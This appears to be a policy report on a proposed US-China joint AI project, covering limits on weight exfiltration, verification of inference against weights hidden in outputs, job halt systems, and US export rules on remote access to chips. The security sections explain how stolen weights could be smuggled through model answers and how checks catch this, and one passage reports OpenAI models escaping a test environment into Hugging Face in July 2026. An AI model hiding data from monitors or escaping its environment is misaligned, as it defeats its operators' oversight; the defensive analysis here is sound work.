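The time needed to copy a model's weights depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights, each stored as an 8-bit number, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (one billion bits) a second, or about 9.3 days at 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second. If each weight took 16 bits, both times would double.

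An operator can therefore slow the theft of a model by limiting how much data may leave the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing the 1-terabyte model would take at least 100 days.

Such a cap needn't hinder researchers much, because programs, error curves and test scores are small. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would let 200 people download 50 megabytes each. But a data centre that serves a finished model to the public may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, so a strict limit there would turn away legitimate users. *Haiku to Opus* suggests compressing the text, since ordinary language shrinks far more than weights do. It also suggests never letting the strongest models write to users directly. A weaker model would handle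 the conversation and send short questions to the stronger one, which could reply with only a few bits. A joint project could use this method to offer Chinese users a strong model while letting very little data out, though the service would be somewhat worse.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has taken over a server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in its answers. Language models choose each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value, so a separate, trusted server with its own copy of the model can recalculate what the answer should have been. Small differences between machines cause a few mismatches even when no data is hidden, so the checker allows for some, but hidden data causes more. Checking takes less computing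 time than writing the answer, because the chips can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time.

In the best test by Rinberg and colleagues, on a model with 30 billion weights, checking left an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200, if the servers send out about a terabyte a day. A leak across thousands of servers at once can finish before anyone reacts, but one that takes weeks gives the operator's staff a chance to step in. Rinberg and colleagues try to slow an attacker who wants to stay undetected so much that the theft takes a year, by which time nobody may want the model any more.

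Their method covers only the answers of a model that the checker also has. It can't vet files that a researcher downloads from a training cluster, because there is no reference copy to compare them with, so the operator has to rely on capping and reviewing downloads. Network caps don't prevent physical theft, so guards and locks matter too. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that the usual protections of a good cloud company would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. A joint project's model would be a worthwhile target for several states, including some of the project's members.

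### Divided keys and sealed hardware

Encrypting the weights and dividing the key among the members, as MacAskill proposes, protects the weights while they are in storage. No single government could then decrypt the stored file, even if it had seized the data centre.

The protection lapses when the project uses the model, because the chips need the unencrypted numbers to calculate with. Someone with enough control over the machines at that moment might be able to copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the hardware keep the code and data in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read. The hardware also produces a signed statement of which software is running inside, and an outsider who trusts the chip's maker can check the signature remotely, which engineers call remote attestation.

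This could let the institute show that it was running an approved program without revealing its data to an American company. It could also let the project run its model in a third country without showing the weights to the local operator. But the seal would also hide the institute's work from the operator, including its code. The members would have to agree beforehand which programs may run inside and accept the signed statements as proof.

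Remote attestation may not be ready for this. Heim and colleagues thought that using it to prove detailed facts about a job still needed development work. Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, still considered it to be at an early stage and would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips. They also worry that it could fail if inspectors don't know where the chips are, but a joint data centre at a known address avoids that problem. China would still have to trust a signature from a chip designed by Nvidia, and I see no technical reason why it should.

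### Stopping a job

Operators can easily cut off a customer. They control the accounts, the network and the power supply, and they already suspend customers who break their terms. How quickly and precisely they can do this varies.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that the company announced in November 2026 for stopping its own research jobs. When a researcher starts a job, the program gets an identification number from Control Room and attaches it to every request it sends to a model. Before answering, the software that runs the model checks that Control Room still permits the job. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a halt, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). If Control Room breaks down, every request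 is refused.

After a halt, the researcher's own program keeps running but gets nothing back from the model, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). This suits a joint project because the operator doesn't need to rely on the user's code. But the system controls the output of existing models, so to stop a run that only adjusts weights and never requests output from a model, the operator would have to end the job through the scheduling software or switch off the servers.

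Someone also has to notice the problem before ordering a halt. If that took half an hour, 225 gigabytes could leave at 1 gigabit a second, more than a fifth of the 1-terabyte model, compared with about 2 gigabytes at 10 megabits a second. A halt order therefore protects the weights well only if the operator also limits how fast data can leave.

The safest cluster would have no outside connection. OpenAI moved in this direction after July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a training cluster that is cut off from the internet and also has internal barriers and monitoring, because the company no longer trusts isolation alone. A joint project can't fully copy this, since people in Beijing need remote access. OpenAI had at first kept a few outside links for tasks such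 as logging and authentication, and its testers found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A private line that carries only logins, job requests and small result files would still be an opening, but it would be safer than an ordinary internet connection.

### What a shutdown can't undo

An operator can cut off a remote user's access to computing power at any moment, but it can't take back a copy of the model's weights that the user has already made. This difference matters more than exactly how fast a halt order takes effect.

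Suppose the institute trains a model on its 1,000 chips for 60 days. If the operator closes the account on day 59 and every saved version of the model is in the data centre, the institute loses the results of about 1.4 million chip-hours. If the operator closes it on day 61, after the institute has downloaded the weights, the institute loses only future computing time. It can still run the model on its own chips, adjust it and give it to others. Neither a vote of the members nor a new US government could reverse that. Permission to download is therefore a much bigger concession than a larger quota, even though the quota costs more.

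Training methods are harder to contain than model weights. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold every year. If Chinese participants learned a year's worth of methods new to Chinese laboratories, the chips in China could do the training work of three times as many. The real gain would be smaller, because Chinese laboratories also discover methods themselves and can learn others from published research. American participants could also learn methods from Chinese ones.

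The operator's tools do almost nothing to stop participants from taking away what they learn. A cap on outgoing data can't stop someone from sharing an idea that fits in a sentence, and someone who has watched a large training run fail and recover remembers what fixed it. The operator can limit what participants see, for example by offering only managed fine-tuning or a finished model, but participants also learn the least from those levels of access, and many researchers would join mainly to learn.

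If the United States wants to be able to withdraw what it shares, it should share computing time more freely than weights or methods. A managed cluster with a firm quota, reviewed downloads and a low cap on outgoing data would come closest to making that possible. China would presumably want the opposite, since nobody could later switch off its copy of the model.

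## How did US rules treat renting chips to Chinese users before November 2026?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law that gives BIS its powers, mainly covers the movement of items. It lets the president control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. When a researcher in Beijing rents accelerators in Malaysia, the accelerators don't move or change owner. For years BIS treated renting as outside its rules, although one could argue that the researcher becomes a new end user. From 2023 BIS took several steps to keep advanced chips abroad away from Chinese companies, but none clearly covered renting.

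### Supplying computing power was not an export

In 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received an inquiry about cloud computing, then a new business of selling computing capacity over the internet. The inquirer explained that providers couldn't see what programs their customers ran. BIS (2009) answered that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) didn't apply to this service, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. A provider that sent customers controlled software, or unpublished technical instructions for using the service, would be exporting those.

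BIS added that the provider didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality and wasn't the exporter of any results the customer took home. By this reasoning, if the Beijing institute had rented an American company's computers and downloaded the results, the company would not have exported anything.

Weapons were an exception, because a separate part of the EAR bars Americans and American companies from knowingly providing goods or services that help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. A cloud company that could tell its customer was designing missiles might therefore need a licence, but BIS didn't ask it to check.

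BIS repeated the reasoning in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which dealt with people abroad who use software on a provider's server without downloading it. They send in data and get processed data back, so nobody has exported the software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that these opinions addressed particular facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. BIS issued them years before anyone trained a large language model, but they were still the clearest guidance available when rented chips became valuable enough to cause disputes.

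### The October 2023 rule

The first chip controls, in October 2022, covered shipments to China, so Chinese companies could still buy the same chips for data centres elsewhere. From 17 November 2023, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the sender knew they were for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would presume denial, refusing these licences unless the applicant had an unusually good case. It explained that Chinese companies might otherwise set up cloud servers abroad and keep training AI models there.

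This dealt with Chinese-owned data centres, but was much less clear about a data centre that belonged to someone else and had Chinese customers. Suppose a Malaysian company had bought the joint project's 10,000 H100s in 2024 and rented a tenth of them to the Beijing institute. The legal question is whether those 1,000 chips were "destined for" a covered company. The Malaysian company ordered, received and owned all of them. But the institute was using them, and BIS had noted that its controls on foreign-made chips apply when a covered company is a party to the transaction, for example as the purchaser or the "end-user".

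The rest of the 2023 document strongly suggests that BIS did not think it had settled the matter. BIS asked the public what additional regulations it might need for customers who develop large AI models through IaaS providers, and how a provider could recognise such a customer. It would have had little reason to ask if renting to a Chinese company already required a licence. In November 2026, however, BIS took the position that its 2023 rule had always covered rentals.

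The duty also left a gap because the sender had to judge who the chips were for at the time it shipped them. If the Malaysian company had no Chinese customers in 2024 and took on the institute a year later, the rental involved no new shipment. The company would then have needed a licence only if renting to the institute counted as a change of end user, and so as an in-country transfer. The 2023 rule did not make clear whether it did.

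BIS was also looking for ways to limit how many chips could work together, whoever used them. It asked for designs in which a group of up to, for example, 256 accelerators could communicate with each other at full speed but with anything outside the group at no more than 1 gigabyte a second. Chips built this way could be exempt from the controls, because they would be suitable for small and medium training runs but not the largest. The Beijing researcher's 500-chip job would not have fitted in one group. If such hardware existed, a joint project could perhaps put some of it in China and keep only the big runs abroad.

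### A worldwide rule that BIS did not enforce

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the most advanced chips almost anywhere. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule included exceptions and a scheme for approving data centre operators in advance. It could have given BIS some control over rentals without overturning the 2009 opinion. An operator in Malaysia, for example, would have needed BIS's approval to get the chips, and BIS could have made the licence conditional on promises about the operator's customers.

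The Diffusion Rule also put certain model weights on the control list for the first time. This would have mattered to a joint project at least as much as the chip controls, because downloading a strong enough model from the project's cluster to Beijing might have needed a separate licence.

Neither part had much practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration's BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule's new requirements, although it didn't formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

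The same month, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS warned that providing access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another embargoed country. This applied the old weapons exception to AI and had the same weakness, since it depends on what the provider knows about the use, which is usually little. The warning may have made some operators more careful about customers with obvious military ties, but it gave them little reason to turn away an ordinary Chinese technology company.

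### Easier sales to China, but not to Chinese companies abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and Nvidia's H200 qualifies.

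In return, the exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders and that the number of units shipped to China and Macau won't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipments. The applicant must also list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS therefore required exporters to disclose the remote users of an H200 in Shanghai at a time when a Malaysian company could buy better chips without a licence and rent them to much the same people.

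The relaxation applied only to chips going to China. For a covered company's data centre in any other country, BIS kept the presumption of denial, even for the H200. So a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. If a Chinese member of a joint project had wanted to own its share of the hardware, hosting it abroad would have made the licence harder to get. Third-country hosting made legal sense only if someone else owned the chips, or if the project wanted newer chips than BIS was willing to let into China.

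BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. A few H200s have reached China in some other way. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university on a US export blacklist bought some in October.

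Meanwhile exporters had become unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips still applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into a different part of the EAR and folded it into the worldwide requirement, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether it had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide one. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that a seller still needed a licence to supply a covered company anywhere outside the United States. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, advised exporters to trace who ultimately owns each customer, wherever the customer operates.

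BIS added that genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". The guidance didn't mention renting. So as late as the summer of 2026, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary clearly needed a licence to receive a server, but apparently didn't need one to rent the same server from another company in Singapore.

### What the gap was worth

The rental business that this gap allowed reached beyond Southeast Asia to parts of the Middle East, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (July 2026), and US export controls did not generally stop it. Some US officials thought Chinese laboratories relied on it. The Trump administration alleged that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, was using Nvidia chips in data centres in East Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, and the company reportedly also looked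 for capacity in Europe.

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calculates that China's access to advanced computing power would rise by about 60% in 2026 if it rented the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as reports suggest it might. The percentage depends heavily on the estimate of how much China already has. IAPS's figure implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while the chart by Abecassis and colleagues showed 231,000 in China in October 2025. On that lower count, the same rentals would nearly quadruple the total. The 670,000 figure is 67 times the size of the example cluster and in the same range as the 880,000 chips that BIS had approved for sale but Nvidia and AMD had not delivered by May.

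In June 2026 members of Congress Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and John Moolenaar (Republican) proposed a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer complained that China was getting around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The gap made a joint project easier to set up but less useful to China. Under a user-access design, a Malaysian operator could probably have given Chinese members logins without asking the US government for permission. But a Chinese company could rent the same computing time with no quota, no inspection of its code and no duty to share the resulting model, so computing time alone was a weak reason for China to join.

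### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been trying since 2024 to give BIS explicit power over rentals. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, three days before BIS's looser policy on H200 sales took effect.

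The House bill would add remote access to the list of things the president may control under ECRA, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person using an item under US jurisdiction over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers both careless and deliberate access. Because the user and the item must be in different places, a Chinese researcher who flew to Malaysia and worked inside the data centre would seem to fall outside it. That might make on-site work more attractive to a joint project, although BIS could still object on other grounds.

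The bill wouldn't ban anything by itself. Latham & Watkins explain that BIS would have to write regulations specifying which items need a licence, for which users, and how it would decide on applications. This could be better for a joint project than uncertainty, since the bill would also let BIS license remote access. A president who wanted Chinese members to log in could have BIS approve it.

The bill's supporters assumed that BIS lacked this power. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, with the Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden in December 2025. McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on rented chips. That seems to conflict with BIS's later position on its 2023 rule.

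S. 3519 is narrower than the House bill. It applies only to users connected with China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only to IaaS. IAPS considers the limit to IaaS a mistake. The bill would cover a Chinese company that rents bare servers to train a model, but not if the company trained the same model on a managed platform, where the provider maintains the system software. IAPS wants the Senate to add platform services, including any managed service for developing, training, fine-tuning or operating an AI model.

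The criticism is directly relevant to a joint project because the managed cluster, where members submit programs and the operator runs everything else, looks more like a platform than raw infrastructure. The table shows how the three versions apply to the levels of access described earlier. Classifying the managed cluster is a judgement that lawyers could dispute.

| Level of access | Senate text (S. 3519) | IAPS's wording | House text |
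|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rented servers | BIS could restrict it | BIS could restrict it | BIS could restrict it |
| Managed cluster | Probably outside | BIS could restrict it | BIS could restrict it |
| Managed fine-tuning | Outside | BIS could restrict it | BIS could restrict it |
| Questions to a finished model | Outside | Probably outside | Apparently BIS could restrict it |

The bottom row matters for the output-only design. IAPS notes that the commerce secretary has already told Anthropic, by letter, that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the controls against military-intelligence users, and it was unclear whether it covered people who only use a model over the internet. Anthropic shut off access to the models, so it seems to have assumed that the letter did cover them. The House text would give such orders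 a firmer legal basis, and then even remote access that returned only answers might need the US government's permission.

### The defence bill

The Senate has not passed the Remote Access Security Act as a separate bill, but similar language has a good chance of becoming law within weeks as part of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which began as a bill about chip sales. The July 2026 version of that bill, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), would have banned exports of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. It mentioned remote access only as something the Commerce Department had to certify against before licensing weaker chips. In November the White House added provisions on Chinese use of US chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), even though Nvidia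 had lobbied hard against such restrictions.

Congressional leaders then agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. S. 3519 had been pending in his committee for a year. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that McCormick backed the remote-access language and that leaders expected to release the full package within days.

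Accounts of the text differ on whether its ban is permanent, which could decide whether a joint project is possible. Eastland describes a ban on selling chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on both sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. A project between the two governments would probably take longer than 18 months to negotiate, so a temporary ban could expire before the project began. If the ban is permanent and has no exception for such a project, a president who wanted Chinese researchers to log in would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

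## What does the November 2026 rule require, and would it catch a joint project?

Until Congress finishes the defence bill, the main legal obstacle to giving Chinese participants remote access is the rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, most joint projects that let them use a substantial number of American chips would need a licence, which BIS may grant. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) tells operators in allied countries that the rule doesn't ban US chips in their data centres.

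BIS issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and BIS may still change it after reading public comments. Most law firms give 19 January 2027 as the comment deadline. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives 18 January, which is 60 days after publication but is a federal holiday.

### When a data centre needs a licence

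The rule's central provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled accelerators if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The same applies to related software and technology. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. Licence exceptions, which let exporters of some goods skip the application, are not available. BIS reviews each application case by case.

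The rule covers the same companies as the 2023 rule, those from Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The countries include China, Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon, and Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. A project that every country could eventually join, as Brundage wants, would have to keep track of users from all these places.

The November 2026 rule is an end-use control, so the need for a licence depends on what the recipient will do with the product. It closes most of the gap that the 2023 rule left when an operator took on a Chinese customer after its chips had arrived. BIS now treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that this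 binds whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. If a project started without China and admitted it later, as MacAskill proposes, its operator would need a licence before Chinese companies' access passed the threshold. Suppliers who ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

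Splitting the Chinese users among several sites wouldn't necessarily help. BIS adds up their access across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Five sites that each gave Chinese users access to 300 Nvidia B200 chips would count as 1,500 chips if the operator ran them as a single cloud. Buying servers from a German or Japanese manufacturer wouldn't help either. Foreign products with little American content normally fall outside the EAR, but BIS has excluded servers containing controlled accelerators from that exception.

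The rule's wording could inconvenience a joint project's non-Chinese members. A licence is necessary for chips "destined to" a data centre that gives covered companies more than the permitted access, so the requirement seems to apply to every controlled accelerator sent there, including those that no Chinese user will touch. If 400 of a centre's 5,000 B200s served Chinese companies and the operator ordered another 1,000 for European members, the supplier would apparently need a licence for those too. The members could avoid this by putting the Chinese users in a separate, unlinked data centre. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating their customers in this way, though the members of a joint project would then share less of their computing.

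The rule exempts one type of work from licensing, computing that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems with generative models don't qualify, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Safety research has no similar exemption, so a centre where Chinese and American researchers only tested models for dangerous behaviour would need a licence at the same size as one that trained them.

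Data centres that already sell a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". Applying by then isn't enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS hasn't defined "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12 million threshold. Since no joint project exists yet, the deadline matters mainly to commercial operators. But if a project rented space in an existing centre, the operator's other Chinese customers might already have used most of the permitted access.

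### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

BIS doesn't say how much hardware would exceed the threshold. National Law Review calculated the minimum number of units in its article on BIS's "new toaster".

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
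| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

Suppose a third-country data centre has 5,000 B200s. If 300 of them serve Chinese companies, their total is 10.8 million TPP and § 744.24 doesn't apply. If 400 do, the total is 14.4 million and § 744.24 applies. The other 4,600 chips don't count towards the threshold because BIS measures covered companies' access, not the size of the centre.

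The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. That threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI, but Chinese participants could still do serious work below it. At top speed, 757 H100s could perform the 4 × 10^24 operations that went into DeepSeek-R1 in about 62 days. Real programs run well below top speed, so several months is more realistic.

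The threshold also doesn't grow with the project. Without a licence, Chinese companies could have about 7.6% of the chips in the example cluster of 10,000 H100s, but only 0.3% in a cluster of 100,000 B200s. A small pilot could therefore give China a respectable share without a licence, but a frontier project could not.

The rule doesn't clearly say whether BIS adds up the access of separate Chinese customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Two Chinese companies with access to 200 B200s each would have 7.2 million TPP apiece and 14.4 million combined. The plural "companies" in the threshold provision favours adding them up, while the rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity", which favours counting each separately. A joint project would be unwise to rely on separate counting, since all its Chinese users would have access under one agreement.

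### How should BIS count shared chips?

The threshold is easy to apply when a customer rents 400 specific chips for a year. But members of a joint project would probably share a managed cluster, where the number of chips a user holds changes from hour to hour. At least three ways to count a user's chips are possible, and they give very different totals for the Beijing institute with its tenth of 10,000 H100s.

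BIS could count the most chips that the institute holds at any one time. The 500-chip job in the earlier example would then total 7.9 million TPP, which doesn't require a licence, but two such jobs at the same time would total 15.8 million and need a licence. A scheduler could keep the institute under the limit by never giving Chinese accounts more than 757 chips in total at once.

BIS could instead use the average over a period. The institute's 10% share would still exceed the threshold, at 15.8 million. But if the members cut its share to 7.5%, it could use the whole cluster for about 27 days a year and stay below the threshold on average. This would suit large training runs, so BIS would presumably dislike it.

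The third way is to count every chip that the institute's jobs could run on. If the scheduler may send its jobs to any of the 10,000 chips, the institute has access to 158 million TPP, even if it never uses more than 100.

Counting the peak seems to fit the text best. TPP measures speed, regardless of how long the chips are used, so it makes sense to add up the chips a user has at a given moment. But the word "access" gives some support to the third reading. A cautious operator could satisfy all three readings by reserving a fixed set of no more than 757 H100s for Chinese users and blocking them from the rest. This would waste some computing time, because neither side could use the other's idle chips.

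For a joint project, the counting method matters about as much as the number. BIS could settle the method in the FAQ it has posted about the rule, without amending the rule, or in the rule's final version.

### Users who take more than half of a data centre

Section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from the October 2023 rule on advanced chips "for" covered companies, applies a separate test. BIS now says a data centre's chips are for a covered company when that company buys them, and also when it is the centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power.

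Neither WilmerHale nor National Law Review mentions a minimum size for this test, so it can apply to data centres that are too small for § 744.24. If a Chinese company used 400 of the 600 H100s in a small centre, it would have access to only 6.3 million TPP, but that would be two-thirds of the centre's computing power, so the chips would need a licence under the older provision.

BIS also seems likely to judge these licences more harshly. When it eased H200 sales to China in January 2026, it kept its presumption of denial for a covered company's data centre in a third country. If the same policy applies to a centre that a covered company mainly uses remotely, BIS would presume denial of an application for 60% of a cluster but review one for 40% case by case.

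Under the equal split that Goldstein and Salib propose, a covered company that got 5,000 of the lab's 10,000 H100s would have exactly 50%. That is not more than 50%, but a brief drop in American use might push the company's share over the threshold. The calculation is less clear if several Chinese companies share the half, because BIS describes the primary user in the singular. Negotiators who want to avoid the older provision would do best to keep the combined Chinese share comfortably below half.

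### Whose access counts?

The Beijing research institute in the example may not be a "company", and the published rule's wording is inconsistent on this point. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote "companies" in the summary, "an entity" in the more detailed introduction, and the broader "persons" for those who might own a data centre's customers.

A Chinese university could argue that BIS chose the narrowest of the three words for the threshold and should be held to it. BIS could reply that the rule's introduction uses "entity" for the same control, as the 2023 rule did, and that it would make little sense to let a university rent what Tencent can't. BIS's answer seems more likely to prevail in practice, because a chip supplier has little reason to risk a violation over one word. Access "for" a covered company also counts, so a university's access to train a model for Alibaba would count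 even if the university was not a company itself.

The rule also lets BIS close this gap by informing a supplier individually that specified chips need a licence for certain recipients or destinations. If a project tried to admit only universities and ministries, BIS could send the project's chip supplier a letter imposing this requirement.

An organisation created by treaty between governments and headquartered in Geneva would have no parent company, so on any ordinary reading it would not be a covered company, however much China paid towards it. It could therefore own the chips. Whether it could let Chinese participants use them would depend on who those participants work for.

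Whether a person counts towards the rule's threshold depends on where their employer is headquartered, not where the person is. A Chinese citizen on the Geneva organisation's own staff could apparently log in from Beijing without counting. An engineer employed by a Chinese company would count even when working inside the data centre, since the condition in § 744.24 is simply "access" and WilmerHale notes that the rule never defines "remote access". The House version of the Remote Access Security Act, by contrast, would cover only people who use a chip from another location.

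This makes an international staff more attractive than national teams. If China's best researchers resigned from their institutes and joined the organisation, the project might be able to let them use the whole cluster without crossing the threshold. But if their former employers got the results, BIS could say that the computing had been for a covered company.

### The four designs under the rule

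The table applies § 744.24 to the example of 10,000 H100s with a one-tenth share for China. BIS has not ruled on any such case, so the entries are interpretations of the rule's text. They assume that the Chinese participants count as covered companies unless otherwise noted.

| Design | Would it need a licence? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| User-access | Yes, because 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP | How BIS counts shared chips |
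| Treaty-body | Yes if Chinese companies log in; perhaps not if only the organisation's own staff do | Whether Chinese universities and ministries are covered |
| Split-hardware | Yes if Chinese companies get more than 757 H100s or, probably, the trained model | Whether Chinese-made chips count towards the total |
| Output-only | Probably for a copy of the model, possibly for answers through an API | How much of the training counts as work for China |

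BIS wrote the rule for user-access designs. § 744.24 applies whatever the operator's nationality, including to data centres that American companies run. The supplier would need a licence to ship the chips, because an official joint project's membership would be public and nobody could plausibly claim not to know about it. BIS separately requires a licence to send chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, whoever the users are, but it exempts recipients headquartered in the US.

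If the project were set up as a treaty body, it might be hard to punish, since states usually give international organisations legal immunity. But Nvidia and the companies that build its servers have no such immunity, and they would need the licence before delivering anything. BIS would therefore have as much control over the organisation's cluster as over anyone else's, at least until the chips arrived.

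A split-hardware design, in which Chinese users have their own chips and leave the controlled accelerators to others, could still fall under the rule because of its provision on linked data centres. If the Chinese and American chips sit on a shared network and divide the work between them, BIS may treat them as one centre. Together, 998 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips have a TPP above 12 million. If BIS counted Chinese-made chips towards the total, a project with 1,000 Ascends for Chinese users might need a licence for every H100 at the linked site, even if no Chinese user ever ran a job on one. That depends partly on how BIS classifies Huawei's chips, and partly on whether a company that uses chips it contributed itself is receiving "access" to them. Keeping the two groups of chips apart and moving only finished files between them would avoid the problem.

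But a finished file may cause trouble too, if the file is the model.

### Does giving China the model trigger the rule?

The rule probably covers the output-only design, in which the other members train a model and then give it to China, at least when they plan this in advance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that, according to BIS's introduction to the rule, the restriction extends to some customers who are not Chinese. A data centre may need a licence when its customer trains AI models for a covered company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one. The output-only design closely matches the last case, so it may need a licence even though it is the design Washington would find easiest to accept politically.

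It is hard to work out how much of a joint project's computing would count as China's. If 10,000 H100s train a model for ten members, one of them Chinese, BIS could count all 158 million TPP, since the Chinese member gets the whole model, or only a tenth, 15.8 million. Both figures exceed the threshold. If China's share were a twentieth, the second method would give 7.9 million and the project would need no licence.

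Timing could also matter. Suppose the members train the model without China and decide a year later to send China a copy. The supplier did not know this would happen when it delivered the chips, and the training did not serve a Chinese company. For the rule to apply, the decision to share the model would have to count as a change in the use of chips that had already finished training it, which seems a stretch. BIS would have a stronger case if the same cluster later improved the model for its Chinese users.

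It is harder to tell whether the rule covers answers sent through an API. The Chinese user gets no control over any chip, but BIS said it was concerned about computing power for "running" advanced models as well as for training them, and the operator would be providing a model in some sense. If the rule covers this, the operator would have to estimate how many chips were busy answering Chinese companies' questions at any time. If it doesn't, a fairly safe version of the output-only design would keep the weights abroad and send only answers to China.

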